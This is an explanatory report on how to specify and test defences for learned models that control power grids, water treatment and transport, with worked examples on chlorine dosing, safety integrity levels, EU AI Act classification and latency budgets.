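# Defence requirements for deep learning in power grids, water systems and transport

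## Where learned models work in grids, water systems and transport

Power grids, water systems and transport networks are cyber-physical systems, meaning physical processes that networked computers measure and control. The hardware and software that monitor and control the physical equipment are called operational technology, to distinguish them from office computers. Engineers wrote most of that software as explicit rules, such as "start the pump when the level falls below two metres", and most of it still works that way. Operators have since added learned models, whose behaviour comes from fitting data. These are usually neural networks, and deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. Learned models forecast electricity demand, set chemical doses for drinking water and detect cyclists in camera images.

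A wrong output from a learned model in a power grid, water system or transport network can cut power, contaminate water or cause a crash. A defence is any measure that keeps the physical system in an acceptable state when the model is attacked, mistaken or unavailable. How much a defence must do depends on where the model is used and on its authority, meaning whether it may only advise, act under supervision, or act alone.

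### The control loop

A control loop can run a pump that fills a water tank above a town. A sensor measures the water level. An estimator uses the readings to estimate the state of the process, which here is the water in the tank. It smooths out ripples and may also work out how much water the town is drawing. A controller compares the estimate with a target and chooses a command, which an actuator, here the pump's motor, carries out. The water level responds, the sensor reads the new level, and the loop repeats.

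The water level h in a tank with floor area A changes according to A × dh/dt = inflow − outflow. If the floor is 50 square metres, the pump delivers 100 cubic metres an hour and the town draws 60, the tank gains 40 cubic metres an hour and the level rises by 0.8 metres an hour. With the water at 3.0 metres and the rim at 3.4, the tank overflows in half an hour unless something stops the pump.

A learned model can take over almost any part of this control loop. It can estimate the town's current demand, forecast tomorrow's, or choose the pump speed directly. It can also work outside the loop, monitoring the motor's sound for signs of a failing bearing.

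### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model, a layered map that runs from field equipment up to the business network, to describe where a device sits. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other US agencies and partners in six other countries, places uses of AI on that map. This report adds the tank column below as an illustration.

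| Level | What sits there | In the tank example | Learned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Level gauge, pump motor | Mainly a source of training data |
| 1: local controllers | Small industrial computers that regulate one process | The box that starts and stops the pump | Lightweight models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or holding a safe state |
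| 2: local supervision | Control-room software and operator screens | The waterworks' display | Early warning of equipment trouble |
| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, operations software | Years of levels and flows | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Planning and enterprise systems | Budgets, work orders | Language models and agents, analysis of exported data |

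The table includes both established and potential uses, so it shows where learned models could be used, not how widely they are used. A model's level does not determine what it is allowed to control. A program on a supervisory server can write commands to a valve, while a model inside a local controller may only raise an alarm. Vehicles fit the scheme badly because a car combines sensors, controller and actuators in one machine that has to keep driving when it loses its link to the office.

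### What is in service, and with what authority

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90% of the state's electric load. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two machine-learning forecasting tools in service. One predicts how much charge the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts how much power large flexible consumers will draw. Both update hourly and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Most of their models are combinations of decision trees, and a time-series neural network adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Staff consult the forecasts as advice on an internal web platform. A learned tool for catching faulty market prices was still in development, and ERCOT lists faster real-time optimisation of power flows only as a potential use.

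The clearest case of a neural network acting on grid equipment involves protective relays, devices that trip a circuit breaker when they detect a fault. When a fault affects one of a line's three phases, the relay can disconnect that phase alone and reconnect it, typically within a second, by which time the fault has usually gone. Sometimes the two healthy phases keep a secondary arc burning, and the reconnection fails. *Practical Applications of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Hu, Mulawarman and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial product in which a neural network uses the voltage of the disconnected phase to indicate whether the arc has gone out. The example network has nine neurons, and weighted logic combines its output with those of methods based on harmonics and voltage angles. In one recorded fault, detecting the end of the arc could have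 cut the wait before reconnection from 1.2 seconds to 0.5.

Hu and colleagues classed most of their other examples as emerging, and they argue against replacing proven physics-based protection without a clear reason, even where it occasionally fails. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes AI as further along, with operators already using it to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults. Both accounts can be true, since a grid has thousands of devices and nobody has counted how many of them use learned models.

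Research is well ahead of this. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the US Department of Energy announced 278 AI projects in July 2026, several of them aimed at grid operations. Models that a team at Brookhaven National Laboratory trained on voltages, power and frequency can finish planning studies for connecting a data centre in minutes, where the usual methods take months or years. For live operations, AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon are testing decision aids in the laboratory's own operations centre.

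The strongest example of direct control comes from water treatment. K-water, South Korea's public water company, completed a pilot at its Hwaseong treatment plant in 2022 and has since extended the system to 43 plants, according to *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025). The system doses coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and settle. Instruments measure the raw water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, and one model sorts the water into one of ten types. Regression models then predict the dose, with separate versions for conditions such as heavy rain or algae, and the plant injects it. The analysis repeats every one to five minutes, whereas operators working from laboratory tests and reference tables needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change. Other models set inlet valves, chlorine and ozone. AWWA, the American water utilities'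 association, describes Hwaseong similarly after a visit by its leaders.

It is unclear how far deep learning runs the plant. Shin names random forests, boosted trees and nearest-neighbour methods as the process models, and no deep network, though the list ends in "etc." MakinaRocks' *Deploying generative AI in security-sensitive operational environments using AI OS ‘Runway’* also reports that K-water's operators have struggled to follow the reasoning behind the system's "recommendations", which has limited trust and adoption. MakinaRocks sells software that explains AI decisions, so it has an interest in the problem. Still, operators who distrust a recommendation can presumably decline it, and who actually has authority may vary from plant to plant.

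Like K-water, the city of Daejeon has turned to automatic coagulant dosing, with full operation at its Wolpyeong plant scheduled from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. Models for anomaly detection have less control over operations. At K-water, they use vibration data from rotating machinery to alert staff to bad bearings or misaligned shafts. Practice in the United States appears more cautious. The engineering firm Jacobs and the software company Palantir send dosing suggestions to plant staff, who can accept or reject each one, according to an abstract for the Kentucky-Tennessee Water Professionals Conference. In a survey of 100 water professionals, WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026) found only 2% of utilities using AI at scale.

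On the roads, Waymo, a sister company of Google, already carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several US cities. Neural networks interpret the cars' sensor data and help choose the path. In driver-assistance systems, similar networks control steering and braking while a human supervises. In aviation, people are more involved in the decisions. Air Space Intelligence (2026), a company that sells prediction and planning software to airlines, claims that its platform "manages" over 40% of US air traffic at major carriers. "Manages" probably overstates the software's authority, because under US rules an airline's dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for the flight plan, whatever program produced it.

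Published cases suggest that learned models mostly advise operators in the grid and in American waterworks, and that they control equipment directly in Korean treatment plants, in automated cars and in narrow functions inside some devices. The published evidence is limited, however. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes limited visibility of where and how operators use AI. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, knows that the state's utilities use AI but not how widely, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). New York's regulator voted in September 2026 to make utilities report on their AI twice a year, with the first reports due within 60 days, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (2026). Utilities may not have this information themselves.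 An expert quoted in Wilden's *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (2026) said that most "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why".

### How a learned model goes wrong

The simplest cause is ordinary error, where the model's output is wrong even though no input has been falsified and the computer is working properly. Learned models are most prone to this in conditions their training data barely covered. K-water builds its process models from one to three years of operating data, so a once-in-twenty-years flood may well be missing from that data.

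Drift is slower, with the process changing until the training data no longer represents it. If a new housing estate raises the town's demand, or the pump wears and delivers 90 cubic metres an hour instead of 100, a model that was accurate in spring is inaccurate by autumn. ERCOT expects to retune its models continuously because the grid sometimes changes very fast.

An attacker can also manipulate the inputs while the model runs. In false data injection, the attacker replaces true measurements with false ones, for instance by reporting that a nearly full tank is half empty. Inputs can also be wrong without an attack. ERCOT traced most of its pricing anomalies to erroneous inputs to the program that dispatches generators. The existing rule-based checks could miss some such issues for over six months, so they might also miss small falsifications by an attacker.

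Contamination happens earlier, when false or mislabelled records enter the model's training data, and its effects may appear only long after training. Lastly, the computer can be unavailable or too slow, and a correct command is useless if it arrives after the overflow. CISA warns that cloud-based control systems can add transmission delay, and that some devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work.

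These causes are hard to tell apart from the control room. A falsely low level reading looks the same whether a float has jammed or an intruder has entered it, and the pump keeps running in either case. This is a good reason to define a defence by the state it leaves the tank in rather than by what caused the false reading.

### How this differs from classifying images

Much of the research on attacking neural networks developed around image classifiers, which label a photograph "cat" or "stop sign". An attacker can change almost any pixel independently of the others, and the usual constraint is that a person should not notice. Measurements from a physical process are harder to change independently because physical laws relate them. If the flow meters show 100 cubic metres an hour entering the tank and 60 leaving, the level must rise by 0.8 metres an hour, so a flat level reading contradicts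 the meters. An attacker who falsifies the level must also falsify a flow, or hope that nobody compares the two, and a learned model does not necessarily do so.

Unlike an image classifier, a controller also changes its next input through its output. If the model underestimates the water level and runs the pump, the true level rises, and an error that was harmless at 2.5 metres causes a spill at 3.4. A controller's actions can also affect neighbouring operators. In thousands of power grid simulations, RAND researchers found that overall performance began to decline as more operators gained AI, because operators without it struggled to interpret the others' unexpected actions.

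Switching off a learned controller can be dangerous, whereas switching off an image classifier usually just stops the labels. If the tank's controller is switched off while the pump is running, the tank overflows in half an hour. If the pump is stopped as well, the town drains the 150 cubic metres in the tank in two and a half hours. A car at motorway speed leaves far less time to respond.

A defence around such a model therefore has to meet three requirements. First, it must act in time. The end-to-end latency, from a physical change through sensing, computing, communication and actuation to the completed corrective action, must be shorter than the process safety time, which is the time from a fault to physical harm if nobody acts. Second, it must check physical plausibility, meaning whether measurements and commands agree with the laws and limits of the process, so that it can catch false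 readings and refuse commands that the equipment cannot safely carry out. Third, it must fail acceptably, so an engineer has to decide beforehand what the pump will do when the model or the defence itself stops working.

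## Writing down what a defence must guarantee

No test can show that a system has met a general aim such as acting in time, checking plausibility or failing acceptably. Whoever accepts or rejects a defence needs to know how fast it must act, how often it may fail and which attacks it must withstand.

### From a harm to a testable sentence

An engineer first names the harm to be prevented, such as people falling ill because their water contains too little chlorine. "The model is inaccurate" does not name a harm. The engineer then works back to the model output that could cause the harm and the authority the model has over the equipment. Next, the engineer decides which faults and attackers the defence must withstand, how often the harm may still occur and how much time there is to act. The resulting guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this bound holds".

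Suppose a waterworks treats 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and a learned model sets the chlorine dose every five minutes without human approval. (All figures for this plant are invented.) Chlorine kills microbes, but organic matter in the water uses some of it up. The amount used up is the demand, and the amount left over, called the residual, protects the town. With a dose of 2 milligrams per litre and a demand of 1, the residual is 1. The plant's managers want a residual of at least 0.5 milligrams per litre in all the water that leaves the site.

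After heavy rain the demand rises to 1.8, so the dose has to be at least 2.3. A model trained on little data from heavy rain may leave the dose at 2, and the residual then drops to 0.2. An attacker could cause the same drop by falsifying the model's readings of the raw water.

The defence is a cut-off with no learned parts. After dosing, the water spends an average of half an hour in a 500-cubic-metre tank while the chlorine works. A separate analyser samples the water near the start of the tank, and a relay closes the plant's outlet if two readings in a row are below 0.7. That threshold leaves a margin for the chlorine the water uses up later in the tank. In the worst case, the water takes 4 minutes to reach the sampling point, the two readings take 6 minutes and the valve takes 3, so the outlet is shut 13 minutes after under-dosing begins.

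The deadline is shorter than half an hour because some of the water crosses the tank faster than average. Tank designers therefore use the time that the fastest tenth of the water takes to cross. With good internal walls, this is about 0.7 of the average, or 21 minutes here, which leaves the cut-off 8 minutes to spare. In a poorly divided tank, it is nearer 0.3 of the average, or 9 minutes, so the same cut-off is too slow.

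Managers or regulators, not the model's developer, should choose the tolerated failure rate. Suppose the utility accepts one missed under-dosing in 500 years, and the model under-doses at most once a year. The rate of missed under-dosings is the number of under-dosings per year multiplied by the probability that the cut-off fails when needed, so that probability can be at most 1/500, or 0.002.

| What to settle | Chlorine dosing |
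|---|---|
| Harm | People fall ill from water with too little chlorine |
| Model output | A dose that leaves a residual below 0.5 mg/L |
| Authority | Acts alone, with a new dose every five minutes |
| Fault or attacker | Any error by the model, or an intruder who controls its inputs and outputs but cannot reach the cut-off |
| Tolerated failure rate | One missed under-dosing in 500 years |
| Deadline | 21 minutes from the start of the under-dosing |

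For ordinary faults, the cut-off may miss an under-dosing no more than once in 500 years. This requirement applies if the flow stays at or below 1,000 cubic metres an hour, the fastest tenth of the water takes at least 21 minutes to cross the tank, the cut-off shares no sensor, network or software with the model, and the model under-doses at most once a year.

A tester can check each of these conditions separately. A tracer dye shows how fast water crosses the tank, and wiring diagrams show what the cut-off shares with the model. The "at most once a year" condition is harder to test. If under-dosings occur at a constant rate, three years without one give about 95% confidence that the rate is below one a year, because the chance of seeing none in three years at that rate is e⁻³, or about 5%. The count restarts when the model is retrained and, arguably, when a new housing estate is built.

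Too much chlorine is a different harm, so it needs a separate sentence with its own threshold and deadline. While the outlet is closed, the town relies on stored water, so the requirement is incomplete unless it also states how full the town's reservoir must be.

### Safety integrity levels

Safety engineers can classify a figure like 0.002 using IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The measure is the average probability of a dangerous failure on demand if the plant needs the function no more than once a year, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour if the function works more often or continuously.

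| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The chlorine cut-off has to reach SIL 2. That level applies to the analyser, relay and valve together, because even an excellent relay cannot stop the chlorine if the valve sticks.

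These ranges apply to random hardware failures, such as a corroded contact. Engineers can estimate the rate of these failures from records of many identical parts. Software fails because of mistakes already in it rather than wear, and it fails every time the same circumstances return. Safety engineers call this a systematic failure. IEC 61508 deals with it through rules on how to specify, write, review and test the software, which get stricter at each level. These rules suit neural networks poorly because a reviewer cannot read several million fitted weights the way they can read code. The 2010 edition advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above.

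Testing alone cannot fill this gap. If the dosing model were the safety function, working continuously at SIL 2, it would have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about three million hours of testing without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years. It is far easier to apply this limit to a simple cut-off and leave the model outside the safety function.

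### Why a failure rate does not describe an attacker

Unlike a random fault such as a corroded contact, an attacker can choose the moment and try again, but repetition alone matters less than one might expect. If a technician tests the cut-off once a year, and its 0.002 probability of failure comes entirely from faults that stay hidden until the next test, then a hidden fault lasts half a year on average and the cut-off breaks about once in 250 years. An intruder who forced an under-dosing every day would discover the fault almost as soon as it appeared, so harm would follow about once in 250 years rather than once in 500.

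An intruder is much more likely to look for a way around the cut-off than to wait for it to break. If the relay takes its threshold from the plant's network, someone with access to that network can lower it from 0.7 to zero. The cut-off then fails on every demand, even though its SIL 2 certificate is still accurate about random hardware faults such as corroded contacts. Nobody has a sound way to estimate the yearly probability of such an attack, because it depends on who wants to attack the plant and can change suddenly when a weakness is published.

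A requirement about attacks therefore has to state what the attacker can do, and the bound has to hold for anything an attacker with those abilities tries. For the waterworks, the requirement is that if an intruder can alter every reading the model receives and every command it sends, but cannot reach the analyser, relay or valve, the outlet closes within 13 minutes of any under-dosing, unless the cut-off has broken by chance. Testers can challenge the assumption about the intruder's access by looking for a path to the relay.

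IEC 62443, the main family of security standards for industrial control systems, follows similar logic. Its four security levels range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against an attacker with specialist skills and large resources, and none specifies a failure rate. A security level is unrelated to the safety integrity level with the same number.

### What EU law will require

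The European Union's AI Act contains the most specific binding rules on AI in infrastructure. It places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The duties on these components do not apply until 2 December 2027, a date set by the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), that date is fixed whether or not the supporting technical standards are ready.

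The AI Act's high-risk requirements will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that have their own EU safety law. However, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to aircraft, trains and cars. For aviation, the European Parliament and Council instead told the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules under aviation law.

The July amendment also changed the meaning of "safety component". A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems that only optimise performance or add convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The chlorine model probably qualifies under that exception, because under-dosing makes people ill even if the vendor honestly describes the product as a way to save chemicals.

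The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) takes a narrower view. It bases classification mainly on whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Assessors should also consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm, so the independent cut-off might take the chlorine model out of the high-risk class. The rules would also cover only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical, so the same model could be high-risk in a large city but not in the next town.

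Those guidelines may well change. The consultation closed on 23 July, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?*, a day before the amended definition appeared in the EU's Official Journal. Even the final version will not be binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

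Worked examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page show how hard the line is to draw:

| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| AI pressure sensor in a water network | Yes |
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | Yes |
| Traffic analysis that changes nothing directly | No |
| Forecasts of electricity demand | No |
| Grid anomaly detection that supports decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes |
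| Grid anomaly detection whose findings an operator checks | No |

The last two rows could describe the same software. The European Commission also says that a provider cannot avoid the high-risk class just by adding a human to the process, yet it excludes an outage-warning tool partly because the tool only gives control-room staff more options. Both positions make sense if the test is whether the system has a direct safety function, but a utility classifying its own software will still find them hard to reconcile.

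Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their training data, keep records, make human oversight possible and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also declare how accurate the system is. They have to work out for themselves what failure rate is low enough, so they still need to write a sentence like the one for the waterworks.

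Many systems already in service may stay outside the Act for years. Under the European Parliament and Council's amendment, a system in use before the starting date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which matters for water because many waterworks are public. Regular retraining might count as a significant design change, which could be expensive.

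In the meantime, older safety law applies whether a neural network or a jammed pump caused the problem. Some of it sets both a numerical limit and a time limit. In the United States, drinking water from rivers and lakes may not enter the distribution system with a disinfectant residual below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours.

### What agencies advise

CISA and eight other agencies describe their December 2025 guidance as entirely voluntary. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and to set thresholds for returning the plant to non-AI control, for instance when the model's performance drops too far. They also say that language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

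They leave the thresholds to the operator, and their one worked example shows how operators tend to set precise commercial targets but vague or no limits on the model's errors. In it, a fictional company wants a model to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The company asks for 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, and caps the load on its network at 80% of bandwidth. It requires only that false alarms be "rare", although they could tire staff until they ignore a real one. A tester could therefore fail the project for missing its cost target but not for raising too many false alarms. The example also has no figure for the share of real failures that the model may miss.

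The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun work on a more detailed guide. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes a plan for a "profile" that would adapt NIST's general AI risk framework to infrastructure. The profile would address the need for deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same output), graceful degradation and fail-safe operation. Examples include monitoring systems that detect when conditions leave the "verified regions of validity" (the range of inputs for which someone has checked that the model works).

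These ideas are close to what a requirement needs. For the chlorine model, a verified region might cover demand from 0.5 to 1.5 milligrams per litre. Outside that region, the plant would return to a fixed, generous dose. However, the document is a two-page concept note in which NIST asks readers for use cases and gaps in existing guidance. The profile will cover energy, water and transport among other sectors, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). NIST doesn't seem to have published a draft of the profile yet, and according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, it is also revising the underlying framework.

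### Safety standards for AI

Standards bodies have started to connect learned models with functional safety, the branch of engineering that IEC 61508 belongs to. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, sorts uses of AI by how directly they can affect a safety function. At one extreme the model makes decisions inside the safety function, and at the other, engineers have separated the model so well that it cannot affect the function. The chlorine model lies between the two because it is outside the cut-off but determines how often the plant needs the cut-off.

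The report also divides AI technology into three classes. Developers can build class I technology to existing safety standards. Class II technology needs more than those standards, but developers can identify extra methods that cover what is missing. Nobody knows such methods for class III. Most deep networks are probably class II at best. A technical report can only provide information, so the joint ISO and IEC committee planned a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

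Under ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), developers of road vehicles must derive safety requirements for the AI component from those for the whole vehicle, and support each one with evidence from data collection, training, testing and operation. The document builds on ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508. The strictest class in ISO 26262 has a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures an hour. That target does not cover a network's failure to recognise a pedestrian in the rain, because this is not a hardware failure. Carmakers also face binding UN rules on automated driving.

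Aviation has the strictest numerical target. Under the certification rules for large aircraft, a failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which the accompanying guidance puts at less than once in a billion flight hours. For learned models, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency has instead started from how much authority the model has. Its 2024 concept paper covers models that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications along the same lines. SAE and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been drafting a joint process for developing and certifying machine learning.

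Rail engineers use the same hourly ranges as IEC 61508, and signalling functions commonly have to reach SIL 4. Work on learned models is less advanced. The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens, developed a safety argument for neural networks that look for obstacles ahead of driverless regional trains. The method covers only that use, so an assessor could not apply it as a general standard for trains.

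| Text | Status | Failure rate or time limit |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with infrastructure duties from 2 December 2027 | None |
| European Commission guidelines | Draft, not binding | None |
| CISA guidance | Voluntary | None |
| NIST concept note (Sheh and Stanley) | Plan for voluntary guidance | None |
| US drinking-water rule | Binding, not about AI | Residual not below 0.2 mg/L for over 4 hours |
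| IEC 61508 | Voluntary unless a law or contract demands it | SIL ranges, for random hardware failures |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary | None specific to AI |
| Aircraft certification | Binding rule, with the number in guidance | Below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures |

The texts about AI contain no failure rates, so whoever writes the requirement has to take one from the older texts. Those were not written with learned models in mind, so the writer also has to find new evidence that the model's errors stay within that rate.

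### Whether a person has to approve

The agencies' preference for a human in the loop is reasonable. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. Operators also know things that sensors don't detect, such as when a contractor is cleaning the intake, and regular involvement keeps them in practice for emergencies. And if nobody can explain why a model issued a command, it seems unwise to send it to a valve before a person has seen it.

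CISA's advice to keep a human in the loop makes sense only where the process can wait for a person. The neural network in the protective relay that Hu and colleagues described could help to reconnect a line after half a second, and no control-room operator can read a screen and decide in that time. Emergency braking also happens too fast. CISA gives "latency limitations" as one reason for its advice, which is puzzling, since waiting for a person makes any control loop slower.

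This objection shows that a person cannot be the safeguard for a fast task, but not that a learned model should have the authority instead. Conventional relays are also fast enough, and engineers can analyse them completely, so a neural network has to outperform those relays as well as a human.

Human approval can also fail on slow tasks. The chlorine model leaves plenty of time for approval, but an operator would have to approve 288 doses a day, nearly all of them correct. People who do this soon stop checking. In risk calculations, process engineers commonly assume that even a trained operator with enough time misses about one alarm in ten. If the operator were the only defence at the waterworks and one under-dosing occurred each year, the operator would miss about one every ten years, fifty times the rate that the utility accepted. CISA itself warns that heavy reliance on AI erodes manual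 skills, which makes the operator a weaker check over time.

The agencies' argument shows that a learned controller needs a check that does not depend on the model, but not that having a person approve each command is a good one. The person may be more useful setting limits and handling exceptions. At the waterworks, the operator could approve a permitted range at the start of each shift, say 1.5 to 3 milligrams per litre, and decide what to do when the model proposes a dose outside it. The model would adjust the dose freely within the range, and the cut-off would handle errors that neither the operator nor the model prevented.

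CISA suggests using safety thresholds and readings from alternative sensors to determine when a person should step in. The AI Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk and the system's autonomy, with a way to intervene or stop the system, but it does not require a person to approve every command. For a relay with half a second to act, an engineer makes the decision months earlier by approving its settings and the conditions under which conventional protection takes over from the neural network.

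## Setting the time limit

The chlorine cut-off had 21 minutes to close the plant's outlet, while the neural network in the relay had about half a second to help reconnect a line. An engineer has to find the time limit for each harm that a defence must prevent, and the defence has to meet that limit even when it responds most slowly.

### When the clock starts

EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, a glossary entry from an association of industrial equipment users, follows IEC 61508 in measuring the process safety time from the original failure. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, measures it from a later moment, when a reading reaches the trip point and triggers the safety instrumented function (SIF), such as the chlorine cut-off. Dearden does this because the time of the original failure may be unknown.

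The two definitions can give very different answers. Suppose a pump fault causes a net inflow of 0.05 cubic metres a second into a tank with a floor area of 200 square metres and 0.5 metres of freeboard, the gap between the water and the rim. The tank overflows 200 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, after the fault begins. If the engineer instead counts from when the high-level switch trips, 0.1 metres below the rim, the defence has only 400 seconds, or just under seven minutes. Either definition works if the engineer measures the deadline and the response from the same moment.

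*The Importance of Time*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, compares process safety time to the "fault tolerant time interval" in ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

### The latency budget

The end-to-end latency is a sum, and the requirement on it is:

sensing + communication + inference + defence check + decision + actuation < process safety time − margin

Inference is the time the learned model takes to compute an output. The defence check might compare that output with physical limits. In the decision step, logic or a person determines what to do. Actuation lasts until the valve has closed or the breaker has interrupted the current.

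A short circuit on a power line leaves little time for the model. According to *Deterministic Networking Use Cases* (Grossman, 2019), most power-line equipment can tolerate a fault for about five cycles, or 100 milliseconds on a 50 Hz grid, before it suffers irreversible damage. Protection engineers use only 70 to 80% of that time. Large switches take up most of that, leaving about 10 milliseconds for communication.

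Suppose the limit is 75 milliseconds and the breaker needs 40. If communication and sensing take 10 milliseconds each, and the defence check and decision together take 3, the network has 12 milliseconds left for inference. However accurate it is, a network that takes 15 milliseconds is too slow.

Communication time is easy to underestimate because it includes more than the transfer across the network. *Comparison of Standardized Protocols Available to Replace Substation Copper Field Wiring* (Dolezilek and Kalra, 2018) lists eight steps between one substation device and another, and only one of them is that transfer. The others include creating, checking and decoding the message.

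Sensing time includes waiting for enough data. Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026), in *A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection*, trained networks to classify simulated faults from 20-millisecond windows and aligned the windows using the simulator's record of each fault. A working relay has no such record, so it must detect the start of the fault on its own. If its network needs 20 milliseconds of fault data, only 5 of the 25 milliseconds remain when the computation begins.

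The margin depends mainly on how the equipment ages. Valves begin to stick and sensors get dirty, so the response slows over the years, and the margin should cover the slowing expected before the next overhaul. A common rule of thumb, which Dearden considers somewhat arbitrary, limits the response to half the process safety time. Over ten years, that leaves room for the response time to grow by about 7% a year, compounded. The chlorine cut-off exceeds this limit, because its 13-minute response is 62% of the 21-minute process safety time.

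Dearden suggests assuming that sensors and valves slow by 2% a year in clean service and by 7% where deposits or biological growth are possible, unless the operator has better data. If every part of the chlorine cut-off slows by 2% a year, its response time rises from 13 minutes to 15.9 after ten years, which is still within the 21-minute limit. At 7%, it passes the limit during the seventh year. The operator could then overhaul the cut-off every six years, or time it after three, six and twelve months to find the real rate.

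Retraining may enlarge a neural network, and an update may add another program to the same computer. Either change can slow the system's response, so the operator needs to time the whole chain again after each one.

### Why the slowest run matters

A safety function has to work when it is needed, so a good average response time is little help. An industrial communication standard from the OPC Foundation defines *safety function response time* as the worst-case elapsed time with errors or failures present. This includes the time a device takes to resend a lost message.

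Suppose a network takes 10 milliseconds on 999 runs out of 1,000 and 60 milliseconds on the other one. If it runs 100 times a second, it is late about once every ten seconds, even though its mean of 10.05 milliseconds looks excellent.

*MLPerf Automotive* (2025), a benchmark for car computers, scores the time within which 99.9% of runs finish. Its developers chose that figure partly because estimating rarer delays needs more samples, and they wanted a test to take about a day rather than weeks. That threshold is sensible for comparing chips but too weak for a safety requirement, because at 20 camera frames a second, one late frame in 1,000 means one every 50 seconds.

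Longer testing does not necessarily solve the problem. *FALCON* (2026), a study of camera-based driving, found worst-run slowdowns of 4.4 times on a graphics processor (GPU) for vehicles and 23.6 times on one in a data centre. On a vehicle processor, the worst case kept rising as the researchers observed it for longer. They concluded that a GPU's latency "can be measured but not bounded", because temperature, scheduling and competing programs affect it.

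A system that meets its deadlines when tested alone can miss them when other programs compete with it. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?* (2026), a neural network sharing a processor core with four other demanding programs missed 19,935 of 20,000 deadlines. Giving the network real-time priority, so that the operating system ran it first, fixed the problem. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), a heavy load on the main processor raised one model's latency from 14.5 to 73.7 milliseconds, while a second version on a separate GPU stayed at about 10.6 milliseconds. The predictions barely changed, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the delay.

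A substation computer that also writes logs and installs updates could have the same problem, although neither experiment involved infrastructure. Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether the computing environment has enough resources as well as whether the model makes too many errors.

Some published latencies are averages in which a single slow run would not show. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Electrical Faults and Power Quality Disturbances* (2026) reports 6.90 milliseconds per sample for a network that monitors aircraft power systems. The researchers timed batches of 1,000 samples and divided the average batch time by 1,000, so one sample could have taken 50 milliseconds without visibly changing the result. They say the design meets real-time requirements but leave testing the integrated system's latency to future work.

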